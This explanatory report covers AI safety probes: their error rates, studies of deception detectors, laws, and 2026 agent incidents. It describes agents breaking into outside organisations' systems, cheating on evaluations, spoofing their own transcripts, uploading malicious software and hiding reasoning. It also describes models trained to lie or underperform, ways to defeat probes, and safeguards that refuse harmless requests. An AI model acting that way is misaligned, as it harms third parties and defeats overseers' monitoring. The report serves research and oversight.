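The proof behind ε in differential privacy (DP) is based on how a procedure adds noise, so it covers attackers nobody has thought of. The numbers for activation-level safeguards come from tests. *Beyond Self-Resolution* (2026), a paper on mechanism design, describes the limits of testing for a similar problem, information leaks. A statistical test can show that a system leaks at least a certain amount, but when the possible outputs are varied, no feasible sample can show that it leaks at most that amount. An upper limit has to come from the system's design, and the paper uses DP to provide it. Testers can attack a probe just as auditors attack a DP system, but for the probe, no proof limits what they could have missed.

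| Measure | What the result depends on | What an outsider can check on a closed model |
|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | The mix of harmless requests | A rough figure, by sending harmless requests and counting refusals |
| False negative rate | The collection of attacks | Only the outsider's own attacks |
| Computing cost | The model and the hardware | Almost nothing |
| Flaws per thousand red-team attempts | The testers' skill, time and pay | Only the outsider's own attempts |
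| ε, for comparison | The privacy unit and δ, but not the attacker | The proof, and the code if it is public |

The amount of computation is the most dependable measure for probes, because anyone who knows the model's dimensions can count the operations. Error rates are less dependable because they change with the data. Anthropic set one classifier's threshold so that it refused 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and it then refused 0.038% of Anthropic's own traffic. That classifier was a separate language model, but a probe's rate would vary for the same reason.

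Red-team results depend on the people who attack the system on the developer's behalf. Testers found one high-risk jailbreak in Anthropic's probe system, a rate of 0.005 per thousand attempts. Even if future attackers behaved exactly like these testers, one success is compatible with a true rate between about 0.0001 and 0.028 per thousand.

Future attackers may also do better than bounty hunters, who made 569,000 attempts on Anthropic's earlier cascade of two language models without finding a jailbreak that worked on all eight test questions. Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that experts outside the bounty programme did find such jailbreaks, using automated tools and substantial effort. Anthropic also changed the questions and rewards between rounds, which makes it harder to compare rates between systems.

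Tests of steering have the same limits, and a steering vector can also damage answers to questions nobody thought to test.

### Could a probe have a mathematical guarantee?

The nearest thing to ε for a classifier is certified robustness, a proof that small changes to an input can't change the verdict. *Robust Privacy* (2026) defines it for a classifier f and an input x as

f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ within distance R of x

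The paper uses randomised smoothing, which adds random noise to many copies of an input and takes the most common verdict. The guarantee then has a small probability of failing, which the user sets.

For a linear probe, it is easy to calculate how far the activations must move to cross the threshold. A change in the activations can alter the weighted sum (the score before the sigmoid) by at most the length of the change times the length of the weight vector w. If w has length 2 and a request's weighted sum is 1.5 above the threshold, no change shorter than 0.75 can bring it below the threshold.

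Certified robustness covers every attacker who can make only small changes to the activations. But users change activations through the text they type, and rewriting a whole request can move the activations much further without changing its purpose. *Position* (2025) therefore argues that certified robustness doesn't yet make a model secure.

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) proves, under a cryptographic assumption, that for some language models a prompt filter cannot reliably reject certain harmful prompts if it runs much faster than the model. This rules out a guarantee that covers every fast text filter on every model. The proof uses specially constructed models, so Gemini and Claude may not have this weakness. It also concerns filters that read the prompt, whereas a probe reads the model's activations and is fast only because the model has already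 done most of the computation.

### When one request in 100,000 is harmful

Suppose one request in 100,000 is harmful, and a detector catches 90% of harmful requests and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones. Ten million requests then include 100 harmful ones, and the detector catches 90 of them. It also flags about 10,000 harmless requests, which makes 111 false alarms for each true one. If p is the share of requests that are harmful,

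false alarms per true alarm = (false positive rate × (1 − p)) / (catch rate × p)

| False positive rate | False alarms per true alarm, if the detector catches 90% |
|---|---|
| 1% | 1,111 |
| 0.1% | 111 |
| 0.01% | 11 |
| 0.001% | 1.1 |

Catching every harmful request would only reduce the number of false alarms per attack found from 111 to 100, while cutting the false positive rate to a tenth would reduce it to 11. The false positive rate therefore largely determines what a developer can do with an alarm. If a reviewer spent five minutes on each false alarm, the company would pay for more than nine hours of reading harmless requests per attack found. If the company refused every flagged request, it would turn away about 10,000 legitimate requests to stop 90 harmful ones.

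A second check reduces the false alarms to a manageable number. If it clears 99% of them and keeps 95% of the true alarms, about 100 false alarms remain alongside 85 or 86 true ones. The gain will be smaller in practice because the two checks will make some of the same mistakes.

Even the companies are unsure what share of requests is harmful, since they don't know what they missed. If that share was one in 100,000 in Anthropic's silent trial, at most 2% of the exchanges the system would have refused were harmful.

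Research papers often report AUROC, which is the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen harmful case a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. A detector with a high AUROC can still miss many harmful cases when its threshold is set to keep false alarms low enough for a company to accept. *AgentDecept* (2026) tested a probe for false statements by AI agents and reported an AUROC of 0.979. With the threshold set to flag 2% of neutral turns, the probe caught 56.8% of the deceptive runs, and at 1% it caught 18.9%.

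### Does a misuse probe detect the topic or the request?

Researchers can at least score misuse detectors, because people can read a request and mostly agree on whether it is harmful. But a probe can score well just by detecting dangerous topics, and such a probe will block many legitimate users.

In *The Entanglement Wall*, Schwarz (2026) trained probes on five open models, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, to separate harmful requests from ordinary ones. The probes' AUROC was at least 0.996 on broad test data, but fell to between 0.70 and 0.86 on 70 pairs of harmful and harmless requests with the same topic and similar framing. A pair might contrast analysing a malicious program for an authorised defence team with adapting it for an attack. At their original thresholds, the probes still caught at least 94% of the harmful requests in these pairs, but they also blocked between 69% and 99%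 of the harmless ones (69 of 70 for a Llama model).

Choosing new thresholds on the pairs still left average error rates of 23–33%. Training new probes directly on such pairs worked much better, and recovered the distinction in all three models where Schwarz tried it. The activations therefore contain the necessary information, but whether a probe uses it depends largely on its training examples. This is encouraging for a company with many hard examples. The percentages may not carry over to commercial systems, because language models wrote the pairs and two of the five models, including the Llama one, had altered refusal behaviour.

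*What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues, 2026) tested whether probes and guard models, which are separate language models trained to classify text, use the written rule when they check a case against it. In one example, a guard model correctly flagged a company that had kept personal data for 400 days when the rule required deletion within 90. It also flagged the case when the researchers removed the rule or replaced it with an unrelated one.

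Across 20 areas of regulation and company policy, the researchers' own probe had an average AUROC of 0.952 with the correct rule and 0.955 with no rule. One guard model, designed to take account of the rules it was given, cited the right clause 91–95% of the time. But when the researchers replaced that clause with one permitting the conduct, the model changed its verdict in only 7.1% of cases.

The audit also included 800 cases in which the answer can't be determined from the rule or the scenario alone. For example, one rule might require companies to delete data within 90 days, and another might require them to keep it for at least 90. Keeping data for 400 days breaks the first rule but satisfies the second, and keeping it for 30 days does the reverse. On these cases, the guard models and existing probes did little better than guessing, and the best probe trained on such cases reached an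 AUROC of 0.67. A language model that reasoned step by step reached 0.85 on a sample of the cases, but only 0.51 when it had to answer immediately.

This limitation matters less for a probe with one fixed purpose, such as spotting requests about chemical weapons, because nobody will change its rule. It would matter a great deal if a bank showed a regulator a detector's high score as evidence that the detector enforces a particular regulation.

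### Deception has no answer key

To score a deception probe, researchers need examples of a model lying and of a model being honest, and a false statement isn't necessarily a lie. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, describe several ways in which existing examples are ambiguous:

- The behaviour may be a reflex. A dog that whines at the door because it wants to play in the garden may have no idea that it is fooling its owner. A model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice may be similar.
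- A model told to play a dishonest character may only be following instructions.
- A prompt may change what the model believes, so that its false statement is sincere.

One workaround is to ignore motives and look for statements that the model believes are false. Researchers then have to find out what it believes, which is already a form of lie detection. Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, asked models questions neutrally, repeated them under pressure and looked for contradictions. About 25% of the resulting labels changed when another model reviewed them with fuller information. The study's detectors were fine-tuned language models, but probes need the same labels.

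In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) of the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) took more care to establish what their models believed. They trained 13 models with hidden behaviours and kept only answers where the model's written reasoning showed the relevant belief. For example, one model used feminine forms when translating a user's sentence into French because it believed the user was a woman, but denied knowing the user's gender when asked.

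Two kinds of activation probe did well on models that a prompt had told to lie, with median balanced accuracies of 0.85 and 0.81. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers cleared, and guessing gives 0.5. On the models trained to lie, the probes scored 0.52 and 0.65. A language model that read the written reasoning scored 0.82, but it had an advantage because the researchers had selected answers whose reasoning revealed the lie. Cooney and colleagues conclude that current lie detectors can't support high-confidence claims about what a model believes.

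Four months later, *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, reported much better results. The team trained more complex probes on about 153,000 transcripts and tested them on agents with secret instructions to pursue a side task. Their best probe had an AUROC of 0.987, compared with 0.977 for the best monitor that read only the agent's actions. At a 1% false positive rate, one probe flagged 25 to 28 percentage points more of the steps taken after the side task began than a monitor using Kimi K3, a large open model. The probe also cost far less to run. The probes' AUROC exceeded 0.90 on five of eight models with hidden goals, seven of which came from the AISI study.

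These results weaken the case that probes can't detect trained lies, but they come from favourable conditions. The agents had been told to misbehave, and the researchers set the 1% threshold on the same data they used for the test. On hidden goals, the probes worked about as well as asking the model whether it had been truthful and comparing the probabilities it gave to "yes" and "no".

Here too, the lack of reliable labels made it hard to tell whether the probe's apparent errors were real. On a model trained to underperform at maths, the probe's AUROC was only 0.63. Hollinsworth and colleagues concluded that the model may not have believed it had this goal, in which case the probe was right and the label was wrong. They have some evidence for this, because the AUROC rose to 0.93 once the conversation included an example of the behaviour.

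The results also depended on the role the model was playing. The researchers trained one model to promote a fictional cloud company to business customers and to deny doing so. Their probe caught 94% of its false denials to business customers but flagged only 2% of the same denials to free users, with whom the model behaved normally. An audit that never triggers the dishonest role could therefore miss the problem.

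Researchers disagree about whether one probe can cover many kinds of lie. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) found that a universal probe improved AUROC by 0.032, while matching probes to types of deception could improve it by 0.108. The paper advises organisations to define a threat first and build a probe for it. In a lie-detection contest described in EleutherAI's *Aletheia retrospective*, all five linear probes the team tested scored honest answers higher than lies on at least one new dataset. The FAR.AI results suggest that broader training data and more complex probes can prevent some of these failures. Nobody has been able to test either approach on a confirmed case of a highly capable model deceiving its developer for reasons of its own.

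### Engineers, regulators and buyers

An engineer choosing between two probes can run both on the same requests and compare their errors and costs. Google and Anthropic chose their designs this way. The comparison is useful even if neither error rate will hold against next year's attacks, although those attacks may also change which probe is better.

A regulator would find the same numbers much harder to use. A rule that detectors must catch 90% of attacks would mean little unless the regulator also chose the attacks. Publishing those attacks would let developers train on them, but keeping them secret would make it harder for developers to correct their failures. The regulator would also have to test the system on the kind of traffic it will handle. In the audit by Sadhu and colleagues, a threshold set on one kind of data could produce a false positive rate of 77–94% on another.

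Buyers can't compare published refusal rates either, since each company measures its own traffic with its own definition of harm. A hospital choosing between two closed models could cheaply compare them by sending both the same 1,000 harmless medical questions and counting the refusals. But it would need expert attackers to learn how many dangerous requests each system misses.

### What outsiders can check

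When a closed model refuses a request, an outsider usually can't tell whether a probe, a text classifier or the model's own training was responsible. Buyers don't see the activations, so they have to trust the provider, as the forum post *Rogue AI Agents* points out. A company could in principle prove which software it is running, as Apple does for its private cloud. That would confirm that a probe was switched on, but not that it works.

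Governments can get better access. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had tested more than 30 advanced models by late 2025, according to its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. Its testers found ways around every system's safeguards, and protection varied between companies, according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. But UKTN's *AI safeguards improving but still vulnerable, report finds* (2025) reports that the time testers needed to find a universal jailbreak, which works across many harmful requests, rose about 40-fold, from minutes to several hours.

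This is good independent evidence of progress, though it covers whole systems and doesn't isolate what probes contribute. Outside testers also find vulnerabilities that developers miss. AISI reports that its biosecurity tests with OpenAI and Anthropic revealed dozens of them. But until then AISI had shared its results mainly with governments and AI companies, which doesn't help a buyer. It has since begun testing companies' internal monitors, and in November 2026 it warned that one component of such evaluations can undermine claims that a monitor is reliable.

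Developers use system cards to report what they tested and found, including unflattering results such as the misconduct that appeared when Anthropic steered Claude Sonnet 4.5. But developers choose the tests, and readers can't repeat them. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, lists linear probes among its members' safeguards. The ways it lists to assess safeguards include internal teams, outside red teams, researcher access and bug bounties. These methods can reveal weaknesses, but they don't produce a common score.

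Open-weight models let outsiders repeat experiments and find errors. In 2025, Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported that their probes caught at least 96% of lies at a 1% false positive rate. When Cooney and colleagues repeated the experiment, they found a discrepancy in the published code that set the threshold. Correcting it lowered the figure to 73.2%. Outsiders could hardly have found such an error in a closed system.

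A successful replication supports a method but doesn't verify the particular probe in Gemini or Claude, because each probe works with only one model. As a partial substitute, *AgentDecept* replayed transcripts of Gemini agents through an open model and applied a probe to that model's activations. Anyone with transcripts could do this, but it can't reveal information that exists only in Gemini's activations.

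Companies could also let a third party check their claims in confidence. Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking architecture on monitorability* suggests this for estimates of how much reasoning a model can do out of sight. The third party would not see the model's design, but it would interview employees and give them a way to report false claims. A third party could check in the same way whether a company runs a probe on all its traffic and how the company chose the probe's threshold.

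### Does the missing guarantee matter?

The lack of a guarantee could limit adoption because some uses require more than a good test score. For instance, a developer might want to argue that a model is safe because there is at least a 95% chance that it doesn't believe it has some dangerous goal. Cooney and colleagues think developers are far from being able to support such a claim, but that lie detectors could still contribute to a wider audit. The experts interviewed for *Loss of Oversight* also consider the more advanced methods of reading a model's internals too immature for safety-critical use.

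The opposing view is that an engineering metric has been enough so far. According to the same interviews, linear probes are starting to reach production, and Google and OpenAI adopted theirs without proof that they would stop every attacker. OpenAI even uses probes to watch for misbehaviour by its own models, where labels are least reliable. A probe that only triggers a closer look doesn't have to be right very often. Most companies didn't adopt differential privacy, even though it had a guarantee from the start.

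The evidence so far favours the engineering view, but it comes from companies that judge their own safeguards and usually keep another check behind the probe. Hollinsworth and colleagues recommend using probes now to monitor any potentially risky model, but warn that false positives may be a problem in realistic use. A company that wanted to rely on a deception probe alone would have no comparable evidence to justify it.

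## Do laws, incidents and customers push AI companies towards these methods?

No known law requires AI developers to read or change a model's activations. The new AI laws mostly require the largest developers to assess severe risks, publish safety rules and follow them. The companies' own rules have had a more direct effect. Anthropic's rules required it to guard its strongest models against chemical and biological misuse, so it needed a classifier that was cheap to run. After AI agents broke into other organisations' systems in 2026, companies mainly improved containment and the monitoring of what agents write and do. Customers have little reason to ask for a probe they can't see, but they notice when a safeguard blocks a harmless request.

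### What the laws require of safeguards

Under the EU's AI Act, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce "systemic" risks, such as help with biological weapons. They must also evaluate their models with state-of-the-art tools. A voluntary Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the European Commission published in July 2025, sets out how a developer can show that it complies. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic signed the code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

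The Code's safety chapter requires safeguards that are appropriate and hold up against attacks such as jailbreaks. Its examples include filtering the training data, monitoring a model's inputs and outputs, training it to refuse some requests, and limiting who can use it. A developer could probably present a probe as one of its safeguards, but a developer with a good text filter doesn't need one to comply. An appendix on testing lists activations among the things that evaluation teams may need access to. That could help outside testers, but it doesn't require anyone to run a safeguard that uses activations.

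Under the Act's timetable, the Commission has been able to fine these developers since August 2, 2026, by up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For models on the market before August 2025, developers have until August 2027 to comply. Under the Code, a developer's safety framework should also be state of the art. So few companies build the most capable models that if three of them use probes, a regulator could soon ask a fourth why it doesn't. This standard could therefore become stricter faster than the similar one in the GDPR did.

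California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies more on disclosure. Its central requirement is that a large developer "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework, as quoted in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. The framework must describe how the developer sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities and what it does about models that reach them. The developer must also report serious incidents to the state within 15 days. But the law doesn't require any particular safeguard or specify how well safeguards must work.

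This gives developers a reason to word their frameworks vaguely. If a developer promised in its framework to run an activation probe on every request, switching the probe off for a week could break the law. Promising only "automated monitoring" would let its engineers replace the probe with something else. Vague wording also has a legitimate use, since a better method may come along, but it makes the law less likely to keep any particular technique in place.

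New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), it requires developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. The bill that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned the release of any model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that legislators would bring it closer to California's law, which has no such ban.

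Illinois's SB 315, a similar law, also takes effect at the start of 2027. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. An auditor with enough access could check whether a company runs a safeguard it has promised, which outsiders normally can't. But if the company has promised only "monitoring", the auditor may have no reason to ask about probes.

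| Rule | What it requires of safeguards | Closest kind of legal pressure |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Reduce systemic risks | Duty to reach an outcome |
| EU Code of Practice | Appropriate, robust measures, with examples | Between a safe harbour and official guidance |
| California's SB 53 | Publish a framework and follow it | Duty to reach an outcome that the company largely defines |
| New York's RAISE Act | Much the same, with faster incident reports | The same |
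| Illinois's SB 315 | Much the same, with audits from 2028 | The same, with an outside check |

The Code is weaker than a true safe harbour, because following it helps a developer demonstrate compliance but doesn't guarantee that the Commission will agree. None of the five requires a particular method. The state laws fit the four kinds of pressure only loosely, because a company's duty is only as demanding as its framework.

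The timing also suggests that law was not the main cause of adoption. Anthropic described its first Constitutional Classifiers early in 2025, before the EU had a final Code or California had passed SB 53. OpenAI's researchers published work on activation monitoring that April. Companies could still have been anticipating regulation, or trying to show that it was unnecessary. Governments had already applied some pressure in May 2024, when sixteen companies promised at a summit in Seoul to publish safety frameworks. METR counted twelve published frameworks by December 2025.

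### Companies' own rules

In most of these frameworks, the company sets a threshold for a dangerous capability, tests each new model against it, and promises stronger protection if a model reaches it. METR found such thresholds in nine of the twelve policies and safeguards for released models in all twelve. OpenAI, for example, promises to have "robust and effective safeguards" in place before it releases a model that reaches its High threshold.

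Anthropic adopted its first framework in September 2023. A model reaches one of the framework's thresholds if it could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In May 2025, Anthropic decided it could no longer rule this out for its new model, Claude Opus 4. It hadn't established that the model had reached the threshold, but it applied the stricter protections, including classifiers that check conversations in real time for help with such weapons.

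The first classifiers were expensive to run, and without a requirement like this, a company could have left them out. Anthropic would have had to break or rewrite its own rules to do that, and it could expect later, more capable models to need the same protection. It therefore had a strong reason to find a cheaper classifier, and the probe turned out to be one. The census law similarly kept the Census Bureau from ignoring its bad test results.

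This is probably the best example of something like regulation leading to an activation-level safeguard, but the framework only created demand for a classifier, and a cheap text filter would have met that demand equally well. The Frontier Model Forum describes the same two steps across its member companies. A model crosses a capability threshold, and the developer then chooses mitigations and judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

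Another reason to doubt that the framework caused Anthropic to adopt the classifiers is that Anthropic wrote it, so the same concern about weapons may have produced both. A company can also weaken its own rules, and all twelve policies that METR compared include a procedure for updates. SB 53 discourages this by requiring a developer to publish the revised framework and justify any material change, but it doesn't prevent the change.

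The commitments still lead to work on classifiers. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) describes a goal set that February: to find jailbreaks in the company's chemical and biological classifiers at least as well as all its bug-bounty participants combined. Anthropic built an automated attacker, compared it with bounties that ran from April to September, and declared the goal complete in October, almost three months early. A more capable attacker should expose weaknesses in probes as well as in text classifiers, so this work may improve activation-level safeguards even though they aren't part of the stated goal.

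### When agents broke into real systems

In 2026 several companies' AI agents, models that carry out long tasks with little supervision, gained unauthorised access to other organisations' computers. *Suspicious Minds* (O'Keefe and Winter, 2026) lists cases at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. In the best-known case, in July, a large group of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Goodfire, which used the incident to introduce its probes for reward hacking, says the agents were looking for ways to cheat on an evaluation.

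Anthropic has identified four incidents in cybersecurity tests. Its models were instructed to break into a fictional target and told that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. Anthropic disclosed on July 30 that the tests also ran without the usual classifiers and monitoring. OpenAI had a similar gap in monitoring. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026), a blog post by someone who develops probes, quotes OpenAI's view that its current monitor of written reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in, if it had been running.

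So in both cases, the quickest remedy was to use existing kinds of safeguard in more places. Press coverage created little demand for more unusual ones. For instance, PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* quotes a security executive, Kok Tin Gan, who wanted better control over what agents may do and which of their actions need approval. A company could provide that control without reading its models' activations.

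Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes what the company changed in the following month. It paused its cyber evaluations and, for several weeks, some of its riskier training environments. It moved high-risk tests to better-isolated systems and extended its monitoring to most other internal use of agents. It also built a classifier that detects when a model is trying to escape a test environment or has unexpectedly reached the internet. The classifier blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic doesn't say whether this classifier reads text, activations or both.

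Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) also mentions that Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. By Anthropic's own account, the move was part of a security drive that began in April, and most teams had met its goals by early summer. The incidents became public only in July, so they can't explain this part of the announcement.

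Anthropic also set rules for outside organisations that test its unreleased models. These testers should monitor the model's written reasoning, actions and network traffic while a test runs. A tester without access to the model's activations can't monitor those too, so companies' control over their models limits how far activation-level methods can spread, even when everybody agrees that more monitoring is needed.

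### Did anyone propose reading activations?

Some published responses mention activation-level methods, but mostly as an aid to investigation.

| Published response | Role of activation-level methods |
|---|---|
| Incident reports by METR and OpenAI on Hugging Face | Not mentioned, according to Henry |
| Anthropic's changes in August | Used to investigate why the models acted as they did |
| Anthropic's later investigation | Weak evidence about two models |
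| OpenAI's description of its internal monitoring, in October | Probes form the first layer |
| Anthropic's interpretability update, in December | Basis of some monitors in production |

Henry found none of the words "activation", "interpretability" or "mechanistic" in METR's 91-page report, and reports the same of OpenAI's, which is 51 pages long. METR's investigators relied on about 1,300 transcripts. They couldn't run the main model involved, and OpenAI told them that its own researchers couldn't either. Without the model, nobody could recompute its activations by running it on the transcripts again.

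The transcripts weren't entirely reliable evidence. According to Henry, METR found that the agents had researched how to alter their own records, and that about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated contained some successful small-scale spoofing. This is a good reason to use a monitor that doesn't depend on what an agent writes. Henry acknowledges that probes can be fooled too, since researchers have reduced a probe's detection rate to zero when they had access to the probe or control over the model's training. An agent that only suspects it is being monitored doesn't currently have that access or control.

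Anthropic's investigation offers more direct evidence. Claude Mythos 5 had uploaded a malicious software package to a public repository while repeatedly writing that its surroundings were simulated. Anthropic later tested which of its monitors would have caught the upload. A monitor that reviewed written reasoning after the fact would have missed it, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to conclude that nothing real was at stake. The new live monitors and the classifiers on Claude Fable 5, a released model, would have caught it.

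The researchers also found weak signs in the activations that some of Mythos 5's statements were inconsistent with its internal state, or more confident than that state. The activations of an internal research model involved in another incident weakly suggested that it had rationalised the evidence to continue its task. Neither finding would have justified an accusation by itself. Anthropic reached its conclusions mainly by reading the transcripts and rerunning the models with parts of the evidence changed.

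Text was much more practical than activations for finding incidents. Companies already keep transcripts, and the activations from a single layer can take up thousands of times as much space as the text. Anthropic eventually searched about 481 million transcripts. A simple scan for signs of internet access passed 9.2 million of them, or 1.9%, to Claude for closer review. This cascade was much like the ones that check customers' requests, but without a probe.

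OpenAI's October account is the clearest case of a company presenting probes as part of its defences after an incident. But OpenAI's researchers were working on the subject well before the Hugging Face incident, so the timing doesn't show that the incident was the reason for the probes. The incidents could have made it easier to get engineering time, but that can't be confirmed from the published record.

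### Why two interpretability teams changed course

Interpretability researchers try to work out what happens inside a model. For years, the most ambitious of them hoped to reverse-engineer whole models. Google DeepMind's team announced in December 2025 that it had moved away from this goal, and Anthropic's team announced a similar change a year later.

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) explains that the Google team now picks problems that matter for the safety of advanced AI and measures progress on concrete tasks. The team had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, which it initially judged by how accurately they reconstructed the activations. The scores improved, but the team couldn't tell whether better scores made the tools more useful.

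Practical tests were more informative. The team had predicted that a probe built on a few interpretable features would handle unfamiliar data better than an ordinary probe, but this was mostly false. In his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda says that sparse autoencoders are good at suggesting explanations researchers hadn't thought of, but that linear probes and steering vectors work better when researchers already know which concept they want to detect or change. His main example is Anthropic's steering of Claude Sonnet 4.5.

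That result favours the cheapest methods, which suits a company that wants to use one in a product. It also came before the 2026 incidents, so they can't have caused Google's change of direction. Nanda and colleagues say they changed direction because the ambitious approach had progressed slowly and because newer models displayed behaviours, such as recognising when they are being tested, that researchers could previously only speculate about.

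In the comments on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, one critic argued that scientific breakthroughs often come from curiosity, and that people who demand a clear path to impact tend to miss them. Another thought the field should have abandoned its grand ambitions long before. The first objection is hard to dismiss, because linear probes began as a way to study neural networks, not as a safeguard. Nanda's answer is to allow exploration for a limited time, and his team aims to check after about two weeks whether a project has led to something they can test.

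Anthropic's reasons were more closely tied to its products. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team now favours work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The stated reasons include misbehaviour by Claude and other systems, which had created a need to find out why a model acted as it did and to explain it to the public. However, the team's priorities had been changing throughout the past year.

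A second reason is that written reasoning may be becoming less informative. Many current models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and a monitor can read those steps. For example, if an agent choosing between asking for a password and stealing one writes "I could take the password from this file", a text monitor can flag that sentence. But if the agent can make the same choice without writing it down, the monitor can detect only the action, perhaps too late to stop it.

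Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026), published the day before Lindsey's update, also warns that some of the most useful monitoring techniques could degrade as AI develops.

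If this trend continues, companies could have a new reason to use probes. A probe for misuse is attractive mainly because it costs less than text filters, which also work well. A probe for an agent's hidden intentions could become valuable because the text no longer contains that information. But activation-level methods aren't ready to replace monitoring the text. Lindsey writes that Anthropic's tools for translating activations into text are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. For now, they are an additional check on models whose reasoning people can still mostly read.

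### What customers notice

A customer who buys access to Claude or Gemini notices a probe only when it wrongly blocks something, because a probe that works well doesn't change the answers. Suppose a medical software company sends 20,000 harmless requests a day. If a safeguard refuses 0.38% of them, as Anthropic's original classifiers did across all traffic, the company gets 76 refusals a day and will probably complain. With the newer system, which refuses 0.05%, the company gets 10 refusals a day.

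Complaints of this kind give a developer a reason to make its safeguard more accurate, but removing the safeguard would stop them just as well. Few customers would object to its removal for their own sake, because a biological attack would mostly harm other people. Ordinary commercial demand therefore seems more likely to determine how a safeguard works than whether a company has one. Complaints can also change other aspects of a safeguard's design. For example, the outcry over Claude Fable 5's hidden safeguard made Anthropic stop hiding it.

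In his 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that organisations didn't use AI for many high-stakes financial and safety-critical tasks, because nobody could fully set limits on the behaviour of systems they couldn't see into. If so, a developer that made its models easier to inspect would gain customers. But Amodei runs a company that invests heavily in interpretability, and he was predicting what customers would value, not reporting what they had asked for. AISI's primer includes financial services and critical infrastructure among the places where agents may now work, so opacity evidently doesn't deter every customer.

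Banks, which have to justify their models to supervisors, have shown some signs of interest. *Ariye Shater and Hariom Tatsat on AI explainability* (Cesa and Cardona Castellanos, 2026) presents a podcast in which two quantitative analysts at Barclays discuss their method for monitoring AI with mechanistic interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings. This is much weaker evidence of demand than a bank refusing to buy a model without a probe would be. A bank that wants to read activations itself also needs a model it can run, so it may turn to open-weight models before it persuades a closed developer to offer anything new.

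Demand could grow as companies give agents more access to their own systems. A business loses little if a chatbot it buys helps a stranger do harm, but it bears much of the loss if its agent deletes its records or leaks its customers' data. That gives it good reason to want its agents monitored. It would probably ask its supplier for fewer incidents, though, and let the supplier decide whether reading activations was the best way to achieve that.
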